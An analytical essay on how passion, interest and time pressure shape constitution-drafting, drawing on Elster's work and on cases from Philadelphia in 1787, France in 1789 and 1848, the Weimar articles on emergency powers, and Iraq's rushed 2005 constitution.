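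This works only if the framers are more sober than the people they bind. Elster already doubted this in 1995, when he pointed out that the French framers of 1791 were not known for their sobriety. They provided neither a second chamber nor judicial review, so little could restrain a majority carried away by passion. In the later paper, Elster regrets having helped to spread the image. He says framers are closer to Peter when drunk legislating for Peter when sober, because they are often moved by passion when they write, while their successors will mostly pursue their interests. He calls this version inaccurate too, though less so. Even calm framers may be acting in their own interest.

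The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi made a more general objection in 1993. They argued that people who recommend that a society bind itself ignore the political process that would have to produce the binding. The citizens and politicians who need restraint are the ones who choose the restraints, or at least choose the people who do. This objection applies most strongly to lasting hatreds. A majority that despises a minority this year will probably despise it next year, so waiting for a calmer time may not help. Elster sees two ways out, foreign supervision and control by a small enlightened group. But a society restrained by someone else is no longer binding itself. In a case of foreign supervision, Romania's framers dropped illiberal clauses from their first draft after strong pressure from the Council of Europe.

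Sudden passions do leave sober intervals, but the second paradox applies then. When Peter is calm, he feels no need for chains and doesn't get round to making any.

If framers are no wiser than their successors, they have less reason to make their work hard to change. Elster concludes that they should allow fairly easy amendment, and he quotes Jeremy Bentham's mockery of the French assembly for wrangling for two and a half years and then treating the result as infallible. Still, a modest form of self-binding can make sense. Just as a drunk man can hand over his car keys, people in a panic may write a useful rule, such as one that makes every later majority wait a month.

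### When a flawed text is the better bet

The two paradoxes pull in opposite directions, one towards waiting for calm and the other towards acting while people are willing. Which matters more depends on what happens if no one adopts a text. Elster touches on this when he discusses the American framers' concessions to slave owners. Some delegates from states without slavery supported them for fear that too few states would ratify otherwise, and he comments that a constitution flawed by interest may be better than none. (Enslaved people paid for that compromise, and a single figure for how good a constitution is hides who bears the cost.)

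Some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Let an attempt in calm have a 5 percent chance of producing a text worth 90, and an attempt in a crisis an 80 percent chance of producing one worth 55. Failure leaves the country with its fallback, worth 20. The expected values are then

calm: 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 20 = 23.5

crisis: 0.80 × 55 + 0.20 × 20 = 48.

The crisis attempt is worth twice as much, although any text it produces is far worse. The picture changes as the fallback improves.

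| Value of the fallback | Attempt in calm | Attempt in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 44 |
| 20 | 23.5 | 48 |
| 50 | 52 | 54 |
| 60 | 61.5 | 56 |

The two are equal when the fallback is worth about 52.7. A country whose institutions have collapsed should therefore accept a mediocre text, while one with a tolerable constitution should be reluctant to replace it in a hurry. If the fallback is worth 60, the crisis text is worse than what the country already has, so the country is better off if a crisis attempt fails.

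The result is just as sensitive to the assumed 5 percent chance of success in calm conditions. With a fallback of 20, calm becomes the better choice once that chance passes 40 percent. Sweden, Switzerland, Finland and arguably Poland succeeded in calm conditions, and Canada failed twice. There are too few cases to calculate a success rate, particularly as abandoned attempts are easy to overlook, but these cases don't suggest a rate as low as 5 percent.

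A country may not have to choose between acting in calm and waiting for a crisis. If it tries in calm and can be sure of another opportunity in a later crisis should it fail, the plan is worth 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 48 = 50.1, slightly more than the 48 from waiting. But the advantage disappears if the failed attempt lowers the value of the later one by slightly more than 2 points. A loss of that size is quite possible, since Canada's failures left people unwilling to try again for years.

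### Crises that bring out the best in people

Elster's first paradox assumes that a crisis makes framers worse at their task. Other scholars think it can make them better. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman uses the term "constitutional moments" for rare periods when the public is highly mobilised and deliberates more seriously than in ordinary politics. Jackson, in *What's in a name*, explains how a sudden change of regime, as in Iraq or Afghanistan, might help by putting framers behind a "veil of ignorance". If they can't tell who will hold power next, they have a reason to write rules they could accept whether or not they hold it themselves.

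Hungary in 1989 supports part of this. Elster describes how Communist leaders insisted on a strong constitutional court in case they lost the first free election. They did lose, and as they had foreseen, the new parliament passed harsh laws against members of the old regime, which the court struck down. Elster also describes how they accepted a mixed electoral system because they believed its majority-vote part would favour their candidates, but then won most of their seats through the proportional part, on which their opponents had insisted. The leaders acted from self-interest in both cases, but uncertainty about the election led them to create a court that could protect others as well. Self-interest behind a veil can therefore produce some of the same results as impartiality.

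High stakes can just as easily lead to obstruction. Jackson notes that powerful groups may sabotage a constitution that would lock in their loss of power, and that a minority may stall if it expects to grow stronger through immigration or birth rates.

Elster later moved some way towards the optimists. In his essay on the channels of constitution-making, he grants that passion can do good and quotes Bentham's remark that times of great crisis are also times of great virtue. Tocqueville thought that danger lifts a person well above his usual level or drops him well below it, and that it lifted the delegates at the Philadelphia convention. Elster accepts that people may need passion as well as reason to overcome interest, but he finds the effect too unpredictable to design an assembly around. That seems right, because a convener can't know in advance which way danger will push the delegates.

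The political scientist Nathan Brown rejects the ideal of dispassionate drafting in *Reason, Interest, Rationality, and Passion in Constitution Drafting* (2008). He argues that in practice people easily confuse reason with interest, and passion with rationality, and he calls partisan interest and passion essential elements of constitution-making. In Ginsburg and colleagues' summary of his idea of "passionate rationality", framers try to pursue their goals efficiently but don't always know what those goals are, much less how to reach them. On this view, miscalculation is a normal part of constitution-making, even in calmer times.

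Brown had earlier given a reason to distrust calm. In *Post-Election Iraq*, Brown (2005) observed that most Arab constitutions came from entrenched regimes that were restructuring themselves or announcing a new ideology, and he blamed "insufficient turmoil" for some of the region's constitutional troubles. Yet he found it hard to think of worse conditions for deliberation than those in occupied Iraq. His point shows that the example above assumes free and roughly equal parties write the calm text, which is worth 90 only if they do. Where nobody can challenge the ruler, calm drafting gives the country the constitution that the ruler wants.

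Some political theorists go further and argue that nobody can deliberate about ends without feelings, since people learn what matters to them through their feelings. Elster denies that emotions can improve our knowledge of the world, though he doesn't defend this at length. The two positions are largely compatible. Fear may help a delegate grasp how terrible a civil war would be and still mislead him about how likely it is. Kant, whom Elster cites, similarly said that enthusiasts may choose the right ends but cannot work out the right means.

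### Rousseau's lawgiver and Honig's paradox of politics

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a different paradox in Book II, chapter 7 of *The Social Contract*. A new people can adopt good laws only if its members already have public spirit and judgement, but people acquire those qualities by living under good laws. His solution is a lawgiver, an exceptional person who gives a people its laws without ruling over it. But a people without good judgement may be unable to tell a lawgiver from a charlatan.

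The political theorist Bonnie Honig calls this the paradox of politics. Her article *Between Decision and Deliberation* describes it as a chicken-and-egg problem of good people and good law that nobody can resolve or transcend. The paradox continues after the founding. In *Emergency Politics*, quoted in *Bonnie Honig on the Promises of the Paradox of Politics*, she points out that new citizens are born every day and others immigrate, so even an old democracy has to keep forming the people on whom its laws depend. Her interest in emergencies follows from this. In *Three Models of Emergency Politics* (2014), she argues that an emergency can direct people towards a shared future as well as towards survival.

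Elster's paradoxes concern motives and timing, and they allow exceptions. A country that writes a good constitution in peacetime avoids both. Rousseau's problem would remain even if a people had fifty quiet years to deliberate, because it concerns what the people are like when they begin.

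## How fear, enthusiasm, anger and pride affect drafters

Elster concentrates on four emotions: anger, enthusiasm, fear and what he calls pridefulness. They have different triggers and can push people in opposite directions, so knowing that delegates are passionate isn't enough to predict what an assembly will do. An angry delegate tends to think a bold plan will work, while a frightened one sees danger everywhere.

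### Anger, enthusiasm and fear in the American founding

Americans went through three of these emotions in about twenty years. Anger came first, and it is usually triggered by an event rather than a lasting condition. Until the 1760s the colonists put up with Britain's old restrictions on their trade, but they rebelled over new taxes that were mild by comparison. Elster agrees with David Ramsay, who published a history of the revolution in 1789, that the taxes turned a latent grievance into conscious resentment. (Some British politicians believed that the trade restrictions were the real motive and the tea duty only a pretext.) By the same logic, a government that steals an election is in more danger than one that never holds any. Angry people usually want to punish someone, and after the 2008 crash Icelanders demanded both a new constitution and punishment for those responsible.

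Enthusiasm came with the war. Psychologists have paid it little attention, so Elster defines it himself, as an emotion that arises when people believe they can achieve some public or moral good by acting despite opposition or other obstacles. Its signs are unusual energy, little need for food or sleep, and a readiness to run risks. *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021), a commentary on his method, counts enthusiasm as an addition to the roughly 26 emotions he had already described. With a list that long, there is some risk of finding a fitting emotion for every episode, but Ramsay's account matches the definition. The colonists gave their labour and property to the cause on a vague promise of later repayment. Their leaders thought it unwise to levy taxes for a war about taxation, so they printed money. Ramsay thought ignorance and ardour kept people from asking what the money would be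 worth, and he called the result "a general wreck of property".

After the peace, states taxed farmers to pay off wartime bonds, many of which speculators had bought cheaply from holders who needed cash. In 1786 farmers in western Massachusetts, some of them led by the war veteran Daniel Shays, began closing courts to stop the seizure of property for debts and taxes. In January 1787 they marched on the arsenal at Springfield, where the militia fired cannon at them and killed four. Elster thinks the elites' fear of the people explains both the decision to call the Philadelphia convention and some of what it decided.

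Whether this counts as passion depends on the kind of fear. Elster distinguishes prudential fear, like the fear of rain that leads someone to carry an umbrella, from visceral fear, which brings physical changes such as raised blood pressure and sleeplessness. Nobody can measure those changes for 1787, so he relies on two tell-tale signs, disproportionate reactions and irrational beliefs.

Elster finds both. The elites expected laws that would redistribute land, print more money and relieve debtors, and they blamed the states' democratic constitutions. Elster thinks the unrest came instead from the injustice of making taxpayers redeem speculators' bonds at full value. Madison defended the speculators' profits as a reward for risk, but many of the original holders had sold their bonds in desperation. The convention gave the federal government power to suppress insurrections and made the Senate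 and the president checks on the popularly elected House. Jefferson, writing from Paris in November 1787, complained that the rebellion had impressed the delegates too much and that they were setting up a hawk to keep order in the hen-yard.

Elster calls this a minority position, and historians have a good reply. The old Congress could not levy taxes, regulate trade or pay its foreign creditors, and reformers had been working on these problems for years. Delegates meeting in Annapolis called for a general convention on 14 September 1786, only about two weeks after the first court closure. The historian Robert Feer argued in 1969 that the convention would have met and written much the same document without the rebellion. The Senate can also be explained without a panic, since eleven of the thirteen states already had two-chamber legislatures.

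The rebellion probably still helped bring about the Constitution. Congress endorsed the convention in February 1787, less than three weeks after the militia had scattered the rebels, and the clauses on insurrection look like a response to it. But even calm people have reason to want troops after an armed march on an arsenal, so all this is good evidence of prudential fear but rather weak evidence of panic.

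### What experiments have found about fear, anger and risk

Elster's account of how emotions affect risk-taking draws on laboratory research. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and made cautious choices, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and made risky choices. They found this both when the emotion arose naturally and when they induced it. Lerner and Keltner traced the difference to people's sense of certainty and control, which anger strengthens and fear weakens. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Elster guesses that enthusiasm affects risk-taking as anger does, and reports that Jennifer Lerner agrees.

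Later studies support part of this. In a 2015 experiment, *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, participants saw pictures of fearful or angry faces before deciding whether to gamble. People normally gamble more when a choice is worded in terms of losses than in terms of gains. Fearful faces made participants more cautious than usual about gains. Angry faces made them gamble more on gains, so much that the wording no longer made a difference. In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017) combined three experiments and found that anger carried over from an unrelated situation was significantly more likely to increase risk-taking in men than in women. This is relevant to the Philadelphia convention and the French assemblies of 1789 and 1848, whose members were all men.

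The closest check on the original work gave mixed results. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the 2001 experiments with 780 Americans online. They confirmed the predicted pattern for optimism about risks in general and about positive and ambiguous events, but could not confirm it for negative events or for people's preference between safe and risky options. This makes the theory harder to apply to framers, because the events they most need to judge correctly, such as coups and civil wars, are negative.

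However, the replication measured how fearful or angry people generally are, as a referee points out in the review record, *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers 2024). A deputy who has just heard that peasants are burning castles near his own is in a different state from a generally anxious man filling in a questionnaire. The replication also included hope, the closest emotion to enthusiasm in any of these studies, and found no support for the predictions about it. But Lu and colleagues chose hope because it goes with little certainty and little control, whereas enthusiasts are usually sure of themselves, so Elster's guess about enthusiasm is still untested.

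The effects are also modest. Across the wider literature, the correlation between fear and caution averages about 0.22, so fear accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in how cautious people are (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Results differ a lot from study to study. A delegate's interests and opinions could easily still decide his vote.

### Believing what one hopes and what one dreads

Psychologists speak of motivated belief when people's hopes or fears decide what they believe. Wishful thinking is easy to understand because it is pleasant. Elster thinks the history of rumours proves that people also believe things they dread despite evidence to the contrary. He calls this counterwishful thinking and knows of no convincing explanation for it.

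Elster's main example is the Great Fear, the panic that spread through the French countryside in July 1789. The harvest of 1788 had been bad, and hungry beggars and vagrants had gathered into bands. The king had invited his subjects to draw up lists of grievances for the Estates-General, and many peasants took the invitation as a promise of relief. Then the estates spent six weeks quarrelling over how to check the deputies' credentials, which villagers saw as sabotage by the nobles. By late July much of rural France believed that aristocrats had hired brigands to cut the unripe grain. Elster (2010), in *The Two Great Fears of 1789*, calls this belief almost hallucinatory. Nobles at court had plotted against the assembly that month, but they had not plotted to destroy the harvest.

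Elster, relying on the historian Georges Lefebvre, describes how the panic reinforced itself. A village that heard a rumour rang its church bells in alarm, and the neighbours who came running to help looked like the enemy. Refugees exaggerated the danger so as not to seem cowardly. Anyone who openly doubted the story risked being taken for an accomplice, so doubters had reason to keep quiet, and each could suppose that everyone else believed it. The panic began in several separate outbreaks, but revolutionaries thought it had broken out everywhere at once and saw this as proof of a central conspiracy. The sociologist John Markoff suggests that panics were rarer in densely settled villages and where more people could read, perhaps because a sceptical neighbour or a written report could counter the rumour.

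Fear of the brigands turned into anger at the lords who had supposedly hired them. Peasants burned the charters that recorded their dues, sacked castles and refused to pay rent. By Markoff's count, 53 percent of the actions against lords involved damage to property and 3 percent involved violence against people. But the killings were gruesome, and the deputies at Versailles seem to have imagined far more of them than there were. The worst news probably reached them around 28 July and 2 August.

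### The night of 4 August 1789

The first proposals were for repression. On 3 August a committee asked the assembly to declare that nothing could excuse a refusal to pay taxes or feudal dues. The assembly sent the text back, and the next evening it heard a version almost as stern. Jean Jaurès, the socialist politician and historian, later explained that repression was dangerous because using the king's troops would put France back in the king's hands, while using the middle-class militia would start a civil war between the revolution's own supporters.

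When the committee had finished, the Vicomte de Noailles argued for concessions instead. According to Elster's *The night of August 4, 1789* (2007), the Breton Club, a group of radical deputies, orchestrated the evening and had made this much easier by replacing the assembly's president with one of their own. Thouret, who was cautious and would have tried to slow things down, had resigned a few days earlier, and the Breton deputy Le Chapelier had taken the chair. The usual account is that Thouret resigned because of death threats from Paris radicals.

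Deputies then competed to give things up, often things that belonged to other people. Noailles proposed to end feudal rights, from which he had no income, but left out the royal pensions on which he depended. The Marquis de Foucauld, who had no pension, proposed to abolish pensions. Several proposals were retaliatory. A duke answered a bishop's attack on hunting rights by attacking the tithe, and when an official of one of the high courts demanded an end to the lords' courts, a noble demanded that the high courts dispense justice free of charge. Parish priests enjoyed renouncing their superiors' extra church incomes. Other sacrifices were real, as when deputies from privileged towns and provinces surrendered their local exemptions. Many deputies had also come from dinner and were probably drunk. By the end of the night they had voted unanimously to dismantle nearly the whole system of privilege.

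Elster finds fear, self-interest, enthusiasm and spite at work on the night of 4 August 1789, and agrees with Tocqueville that nobody can determine how much each contributed. Patrick Kessel, who wrote the most detailed study of the night, thinks that fear dominated, while Michael Fitzsimmons thinks that altruism and a sense of renewal far outweighed calculation. The journal of the deputy Adrien Duquesnoy contains evidence for both views. His entry for 5 August was enthusiastic, but on the 11th he put the whole thing down to fear and vengeance. Elster prefers the later entry because he finds a calm witness who says the enthusiasm was false more credible than an enthusiastic one who says it was real. But Duquesnoy was disillusioned by then, so the later entry may not count as calm testimony.

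Elster cites the letters of the Comte de Ferrières, a noble deputy, as evidence of visceral fear. On 7 August Ferrières told his wife to sell the sheep and oxen at any price and to move money, documents and even mattresses secretly from their castle to their house in Poitiers. Three days later he told her to go there with their daughters, even if the harvest suffered. By mid-August he was withdrawing some of these orders. To Elster this looks like an emotion that prompted hasty action and then faded. But a prudent man might have given the same orders and later withdrawn some of them, since other nobles were losing their castles and the countryside had calmed down by the middle of the month. Ferrières also wrote the letters after the vote, so they are only indirect evidence of what he felt while voting.

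The concessions may have done little to restore order. Tocqueville believed that concessions make people more sensitive to the grievances that remain. Markoff's figures don't support him in this case, because the unrest did not flare up again when news of the decrees arrived. But the unrest had died down before the news could have reached the provinces, so the decrees can't have caused the decline.

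### Why the deputies did not wait three days

On 28 July, the assembly had adopted a rule requiring any legislative or constitutional proposal to be discussed on three different days. Many deputies knew that the British Parliament required several readings of a bill, and they wanted the same protection against impulsive decisions. The assembly ignored the rule when it voted on 4 August. When Foucauld objected two days later, one supporter of the decrees replied that "an élan of patriotism does not need three days", and another that nobody could waver in such sentiments, so waiting would waste time. Other deputies pointed out that three days had passed anyway.

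The claim that nobody could waver was wrong, and it is a clear case of the hot–cold empathy gap. Kessel devotes a chapter to the regrets that followed, and in September one deputy's correspondent wrote of sacrifices that landowners had made in a moment of delirium.

Yet some deputies seem to have foreseen these regrets and hurried because of them. The Baron de Custine said he opposed delay because belated repentance might spoil a noble act. Several deputies rushed the news to their provinces, perhaps so that nobody, themselves included, could back out. Elster calls this reading speculative and admits that it doesn't fit the empathy gap, though he still thinks most people feeling a strong emotion can't imagine it ending. If he is right about both groups, some deputies broke the rule because they didn't expect to have second thoughts, while others did so to act before second thoughts could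 stop them.

This makes delay rules look weaker than they do on paper. The economist George Loewenstein, who described the hot–cold gap, also described its reverse, in which calm people fail to imagine how they will behave when they are angry or afraid. The deputies who adopted the three-day rule may have made that mistake, because they gave nobody the power to enforce it. Étienne Dumont, who edited Bentham's work on parliamentary procedure, argued that a single chamber can disregard even the best rules whenever it likes. A second chamber can reject anything the first has passed improperly.

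Two chambers may still share the same mood. In 1964 the US House of Representatives passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which opened the way to full-scale war in Vietnam, by 416 votes to 0. The Senate, which is supposed to be the calmer body, passed it by 88 to 2.

### Paris in 1848

Tocqueville's memoir of 1848 shows how emotion can reach drafters who don't share it. He sat on the drafting committee and saw a country with a "frenzied desire" to have the work finished and an assembly that constantly goaded the committee on. The pressure of revolutionary ideas drove even the members least open to them further than they meant to go, sometimes in another direction altogether, and they hardly noticed. Tocqueville wrote this two or three years later and disliked parts of the constitution, so he had some reason to blame the atmosphere, but his account is more believable because he is also describing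 his own failure.

Elster's main example of wishful thinking in the constitution itself is the popularly elected presidency, which the framers adopted despite their fear of Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte. The poet and politician Alphonse de Lamartine urged the assembly to let God and the people decide, then ran for president himself and received less than one percent of the vote.

The last-minute clause against a coup made it high treason for the president to dissolve the assembly. If he did, he lost his office, citizens had to disobey him, and his powers passed to the assembly. But the clause could work only if soldiers and officials obeyed the assembly rather than the president. When Bonaparte dissolved the assembly in December 1851, more than 200 deputies, including Tocqueville, met in a Paris town hall and declared him deposed under the clause, but troops arrested them.

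Besides wishful thinking, Elster suggests a motive closer to pride, which is that the framers were afraid of looking afraid. They also had a respectable reason to accept the risk. The republic had just given every man the vote, so the framers could hardly say that they didn't trust voters to choose the president.

### Bentham on twelve hundred infallible men

Pridefulness is a good opinion of oneself that extends to whatever is one's own, whereas ordinary pride is a response to something one has done. Elster's other three emotions usually arise in response to an event, but pridefulness can last as long as an assembly sits. Framers are especially prone to it because they know they are making history.

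Elster argues that parliaments that write constitutions overrate the importance of parliaments out of pridefulness. Ginsburg and colleagues found no such bias in their data, which counts against him. He replies that their data are a poor test because they include, for example, four constitutions enacted by the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo. His objection is fair, but he doesn't provide a count of his own.

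He also uses it to explain why framers make their work so hard to change. The French constitution of 1791, which lasted less than a year, barred the first two legislatures from proposing any amendment. After that, three legislatures in a row had to ask for the same change before a fourth could make it. Each legislature sat for two years, so no amendment was possible for about ten years.

Bentham mocked the framers of the French constitution of 1791 for acting as if they were infallible. He wrote that they were ordinary men who, after much arguing, resolved that 25 million people would be satisfied forever with every part of a text that had not fully satisfied any of its makers.

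Bentham doesn't mention pride, and Elster claims only that the passage is consistent with it. Prudential fear would explain the amendment rule equally well, because even modest framers have reason to make their work hard to change if they expect the king's friends or the radicals to undo it.

Making a constitution hard to amend can be dangerous, whatever the drafters' motive. The French constitution of 1848 allowed revision only if three quarters of the assembly voted to call a new constituent assembly. Tocqueville opposed this rule and compared the French to lunatics whom people avoid tying up for fear of making them furious. In July 1851 the assembly voted 446 to 278 for a revision that would have let Bonaparte stand for a second term, but this fell short of three quarters. He staged a coup less than five months later. He might have seized power anyway, but the rule had blocked his legal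 way to stay in office.

### What passion can do against interests

The seventeenth-century moralist La Bruyère wrote that passion easily overcomes reason, but that its great triumph is to conquer interest. Elster adds that interest also easily defeats reason, unless passion is on reason's side. Even fear and vengeance served a good end on 4 August. Duquesnoy, though sour by the 11th, concluded that they had produced the public good.

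Shared anger at Britain had a similar effect on the American colonies. Their interests differed so much that Elster doubts they could have acted together in 1774 without it. After the war, the same differences got in the way of cooperation again.

Drafters' self-interest can also return before they finish their work. In spring 1790 the French assembly tried to take back by law part of what it had given away on 4 August. It could not take back everything, because the peasants had heard the news and considered the matter settled. In July 1793 the revolutionaries abolished the remaining feudal dues without compensation.

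The division of France into departments lasted longer, and most of the original departments still exist. Privileged groups had blocked a new map before the revolution, but on the night of 4 August deputies from the provinces gave up many of the local privileges that had made the old boundaries worth defending. The assembly began discussing the plan that autumn, and over the winter its committees drew the boundaries of 83 departments while rival towns lobbied to become their capitals.

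## What time pressure does to a constitution

The French deputies who broke their three-day rule on 4 August 1789 felt they could not wait, although nothing outside the hall required a vote that night. Norway's framers in 1814 had a better reason to hurry, because the Swedish crown prince would soon return from the war against Napoleon and claim their country. Iraq's drafters in 2005 could have postponed their deadline under the interim constitution, but the United States pressed them to keep it. All three groups wrote quickly, but a remedy for one kind of haste may be useless against another. A cooling-off rule may restrain deputies who feel they cannot wait, but it won't delay an approaching army. If a deadline was set for convenience, the people in charge can move it.

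### Urgency and real deadlines

Elster thinks that urgency, or what he also calls an aversion to inaction, arguably clouded people's judgement in Iceland after the 2008 crash. Icelanders badly wanted to do something, and writing a new constitution was one way to act. Their existing constitution had flaws, so it was easy to believe that those flaws had caused the crisis. But banks in many other countries had overreached in the same way, and hardly anyone there blamed the constitution.

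When a deadline is real, it can be rational to decide on poor information. The First Continental Congress, a meeting of delegates from the American colonies in 1774, had to settle how it would vote. It could have weighted votes by population or wealth, but it had no reliable figures, so it gave each colony one vote and recorded the lack of information as its reason. Elster thinks that trying to collect the figures would have been irrational. But the Articles of Confederation kept this makeshift rule, and Delaware sent its delegates to the Philadelphia convention in 1787 with orders not to give it up. The small states would probably have asked for equality anyway, but by then they were defending a rule they already had, and they came away with equal representation in the Senate.

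### How long drafting takes

Durations varied widely around the median of ten months. In the 148 cases that Ginsburg and colleagues could date, the mean was 16 months and the standard deviation was 22. Since durations can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that a few cases took much longer than the rest.

Romania's 1938 constitution, which set up a royal dictatorship, may have been made faster than any other. A new cabinet took office on 12 February and announced that it would appoint a drafting commission. The text appeared on 21 February. Romanians voted on it aloud three days later, under a state of siege, and the king put it into force on 27 February. Myanmar's military government, by contrast, spent 17 years on its 2008 constitution, then refused to postpone the referendum when one of the worst natural disasters in the country's history struck.

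Japan's constitution of 1946 took eight months to make, which is much closer to the average than its reputation suggests. A small group of American officials in the occupation authority wrote the basic draft in little over a week, and elections, parliamentary debate and the emperor's approval took up the rest of the time. Japan did not amend the constitution in the next 75 years.

Ginsburg and colleagues have the impression, which they call anecdotal, that very short and very long constitution-making processes both occur mainly in non-democracies. The public has no time to organise during a short process and loses interest during a long one.

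Calendar time is a crude measure of haste. Germany's 1919 constitution took a little under seven months from the election of the assembly to final approval, and Iraq's 2005 constitution took eight and a half. Neither was unusually fast by world standards, yet they are two of the most common examples of the damage haste can do. In both countries, the drafters could work on the constitution for only part of that time.

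### Articles 25 and 48 of the Weimar constitution

Germany's National Assembly met in Weimar in February 1919 because Berlin was too dangerous. During the six months it spent on the constitution, it also had to decide whether to accept the Treaty of Versailles.

Article 48 gave the president emergency powers, including the use of armed force, but he had to suspend any measure if the Reichstag, the parliament, demanded it. Article 25 let him dissolve the Reichstag, though only once for the same reason, and a new election had to follow within 60 days.

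Each article looks reasonable alone. Together they worked as follows:

1. The president issues an emergency decree under Article 48.
2. The Reichstag votes to cancel it, or is about to.
3. The president dissolves the Reichstag under Article 25, or threatens to.
4. Until a new Reichstag meets, no parliament is sitting that could cancel a decree.
5. Deputies who fear losing their seats learn to leave the decrees alone.

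The limit of one dissolution for the same reason gave little protection, since a president could give a different reason the next time.

In July 1930 the Reichstag cancelled the decrees Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had used to enact his budget. President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, and the government reissued the decrees in revised form. In the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. From then on the Reichstag mostly tolerated government by decree, chancellors depended on the president rather than on a majority, and in January 1933 Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor. The economic slump would have helped the Nazis at any election, but the two articles made it possible to keep governing Germany without a parliamentary majority.

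To find such a flaw, someone has to ask, for each check in the text, what the person it restrains could do under all the other articles. Nobody can finish this until the text is nearly complete, and by then a hurried assembly has little time left.

It is less certain that haste was to blame, since Elster cites no debates showing that nobody saw the problem. Some members may have seen it and wanted a strong president anyway. Article 48 also called for a law to settle the details, but no Reichstag ever passed one, even though Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article heavily in the early 1920s. Germany therefore had about ten years to repair the check, several of them fairly calm.

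### Iraq's deadline of 15 August 2005

In March 2004 the American-led occupation authority issued an interim constitution for Iraq, the Transitional Administrative Law. It gave an elected National Assembly until 15 August 2005 to write a permanent constitution and required a referendum by 15 October. Article 61(F) let the assembly extend the process by up to six months if it acted by 1 August.

The timetable went wrong at the January election. Sunni Arabs, perhaps a fifth of the population, had dominated politics under Saddam Hussein. Most of their leaders called for a boycott, and insurgents intimidated Sunnis who wanted to vote. Sunni Arabs won only 17 of the 275 seats. The Shia and Kurdish parties eventually agreed to add unelected Sunni members to the drafting committee.

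Morrow (2005) gives the dates in *Iraq's Constitutional Process II*. He worked with the negotiators in Baghdad that summer for the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress funds.

| Date in 2005 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January | Voters elect the National Assembly |
| 28 April | The parties finish negotiating over the cabinet |
| 10 May | The assembly forms a drafting committee of 55, without Sunni Arab representation |
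| 23 May | Humam Hamoudi, a Shia cleric, becomes its chairman |
| 8 July | The added Sunni Arab members attend their first meeting |
| 19 July | Assassins kill one of them, and others stay away until 25 July |
| 1 August | The assembly lets the last day for an extension pass |
| 8 August | Party leaders take the negotiations away from the committee |
| 15 August | The assembly misses the deadline and gives itself another week |
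| 22 and 25 August | The leadership announces further delays |
| 28 August | The assembly receives a draft |
| 18 September | The assembly approves a revised draft and sends it to the United Nations |
| 15 October | Iraqis vote in the referendum |

So the Sunni members had one month on the committee, and those who stayed away after the killing had about 25 days. Morrow writes in a later account, *Deconstituting Mesopotamia*, that on 13 July the Sunni members saw drafts in which subcommittees had already settled nearly everything except the division of power between Baghdad and the regions.

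After 8 August a handful of Shia and Kurdish leaders negotiated in private houses and sometimes in the American embassy. Committee members called this group "the kitchen". The Sunni members often asked to attend, but the leaders seldom invited them. On 12 August the embassy circulated its own version of the constitution in English, marked up as changes to the committee's draft.

Other groups lost their access too. The committee had nine women and several members from small minorities, but the kitchen had no one from either group. The committee's draft had listed the Shabak and the Armenians among Iraq's peoples. The leaders replaced that list with one that omitted both, without asking the council that represented the minorities. A unit meant to collect the public's views had at most eight weeks and could not report to the committee before the deadline.

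Hamoudi had told the committee on 31 July that he wanted to extend the work to 15 September. Senior Kurdish and Shia negotiators also favoured more time. But the American ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, had been meeting party leaders to insist on the original date, and Morrow considers American pressure the main reason the assembly did not use Article 61(F). The assembly approved its final text three days after the date Hamoudi had proposed, so refusing the extension had saved no time. It had spent the last six weeks on improvised talks instead of committee work.

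The assembly had also put its own legality in doubt. The interim constitution required it to dissolve and hold new elections if it missed the deadline without an extension. On 15 August the members apparently amended that rule by the necessary three-quarters majority, but Morrow found no formal amendment authorizing the later delays.

Nearly 80 percent of voters approved the constitution, but 97 percent voted no in the mainly Sunni province of Anbar, as did 82 percent in Salahaddin. The text would have failed if two-thirds of voters in each of any three of the 18 provinces had rejected it. In Ninevah, the province most likely to be the third, 55 percent voted no, about 12 points short of that threshold. Morrow thinks the process probably strengthened the insurgency and accelerated the slide into civil war. That is hard to prove, since the insurgency was well under way before drafting began.

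### The case for keeping to the date

American officials said they wanted to keep up the momentum of Iraq's political process. Many people suspected that the Bush administration mainly wanted a success to show American voters, but Morrow doesn't present this as an established fact.

Opponents of the deadline acknowledged a more serious argument for keeping it. Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, granted in *Iraq* (2005) that missing the date would let the insurgents score political points, and that a successful process could dry up their support. It still concluded that the dangers of a hurried text far outweighed those of delay, and in June it recommended taking the full six months. A constitution could win people away from the insurgency only if they accepted it.

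Kurdish and Shia negotiators also privately accused the Sunni members of trying to make the assembly miss the deadline, which would force new elections and probably give Sunni Arabs more seats. This worry was a reason to avoid an unplanned overrun but hardly to refuse an extension, because a lawful extension made by 1 August would have removed the threat of dissolution for up to six months.

In July 2005, Brown argued in *Iraq's Constitutional Process Plunges Ahead* that the original political reasons for the deadline had lost much of their relevance. He warned that a rushed text might include every group's demands without resolving the differences between them.

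### Whether more time would have helped Iraq

Morrow believes that it would, but he also gives reasons for doubt. The committee's discussions were often abstract, nobody took minutes, and party leaders had not told their representatives what they could concede. In July a powerful Shia party began to demand a large Shia region in the south, to match the Kurdish one in the north. Sunni Arabs feared ending up between two oil-rich regions, and more talks might not have resolved that disagreement, however long they lasted.

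Sunni opinion on federalism had begun to shift. Some influential Sunnis were coming to accept self-government for individual provinces, and no Sunni negotiator strongly opposed an autonomous Kurdistan. The Sunnis definitively rejected regional federalism only after the committee had lost its role. In late July, 52 percent of Sunni Arabs interviewed said federalism would divide Iraq, and 47 percent said it would cause civil war. A year earlier, many Shia had also seen federalism as a code word for Kurdish separation, but their views had shifted after several months of discussion. United Nations advisers were explaining to the Sunni members how federalism worked in other divided countries, but those conversations broke off in August.

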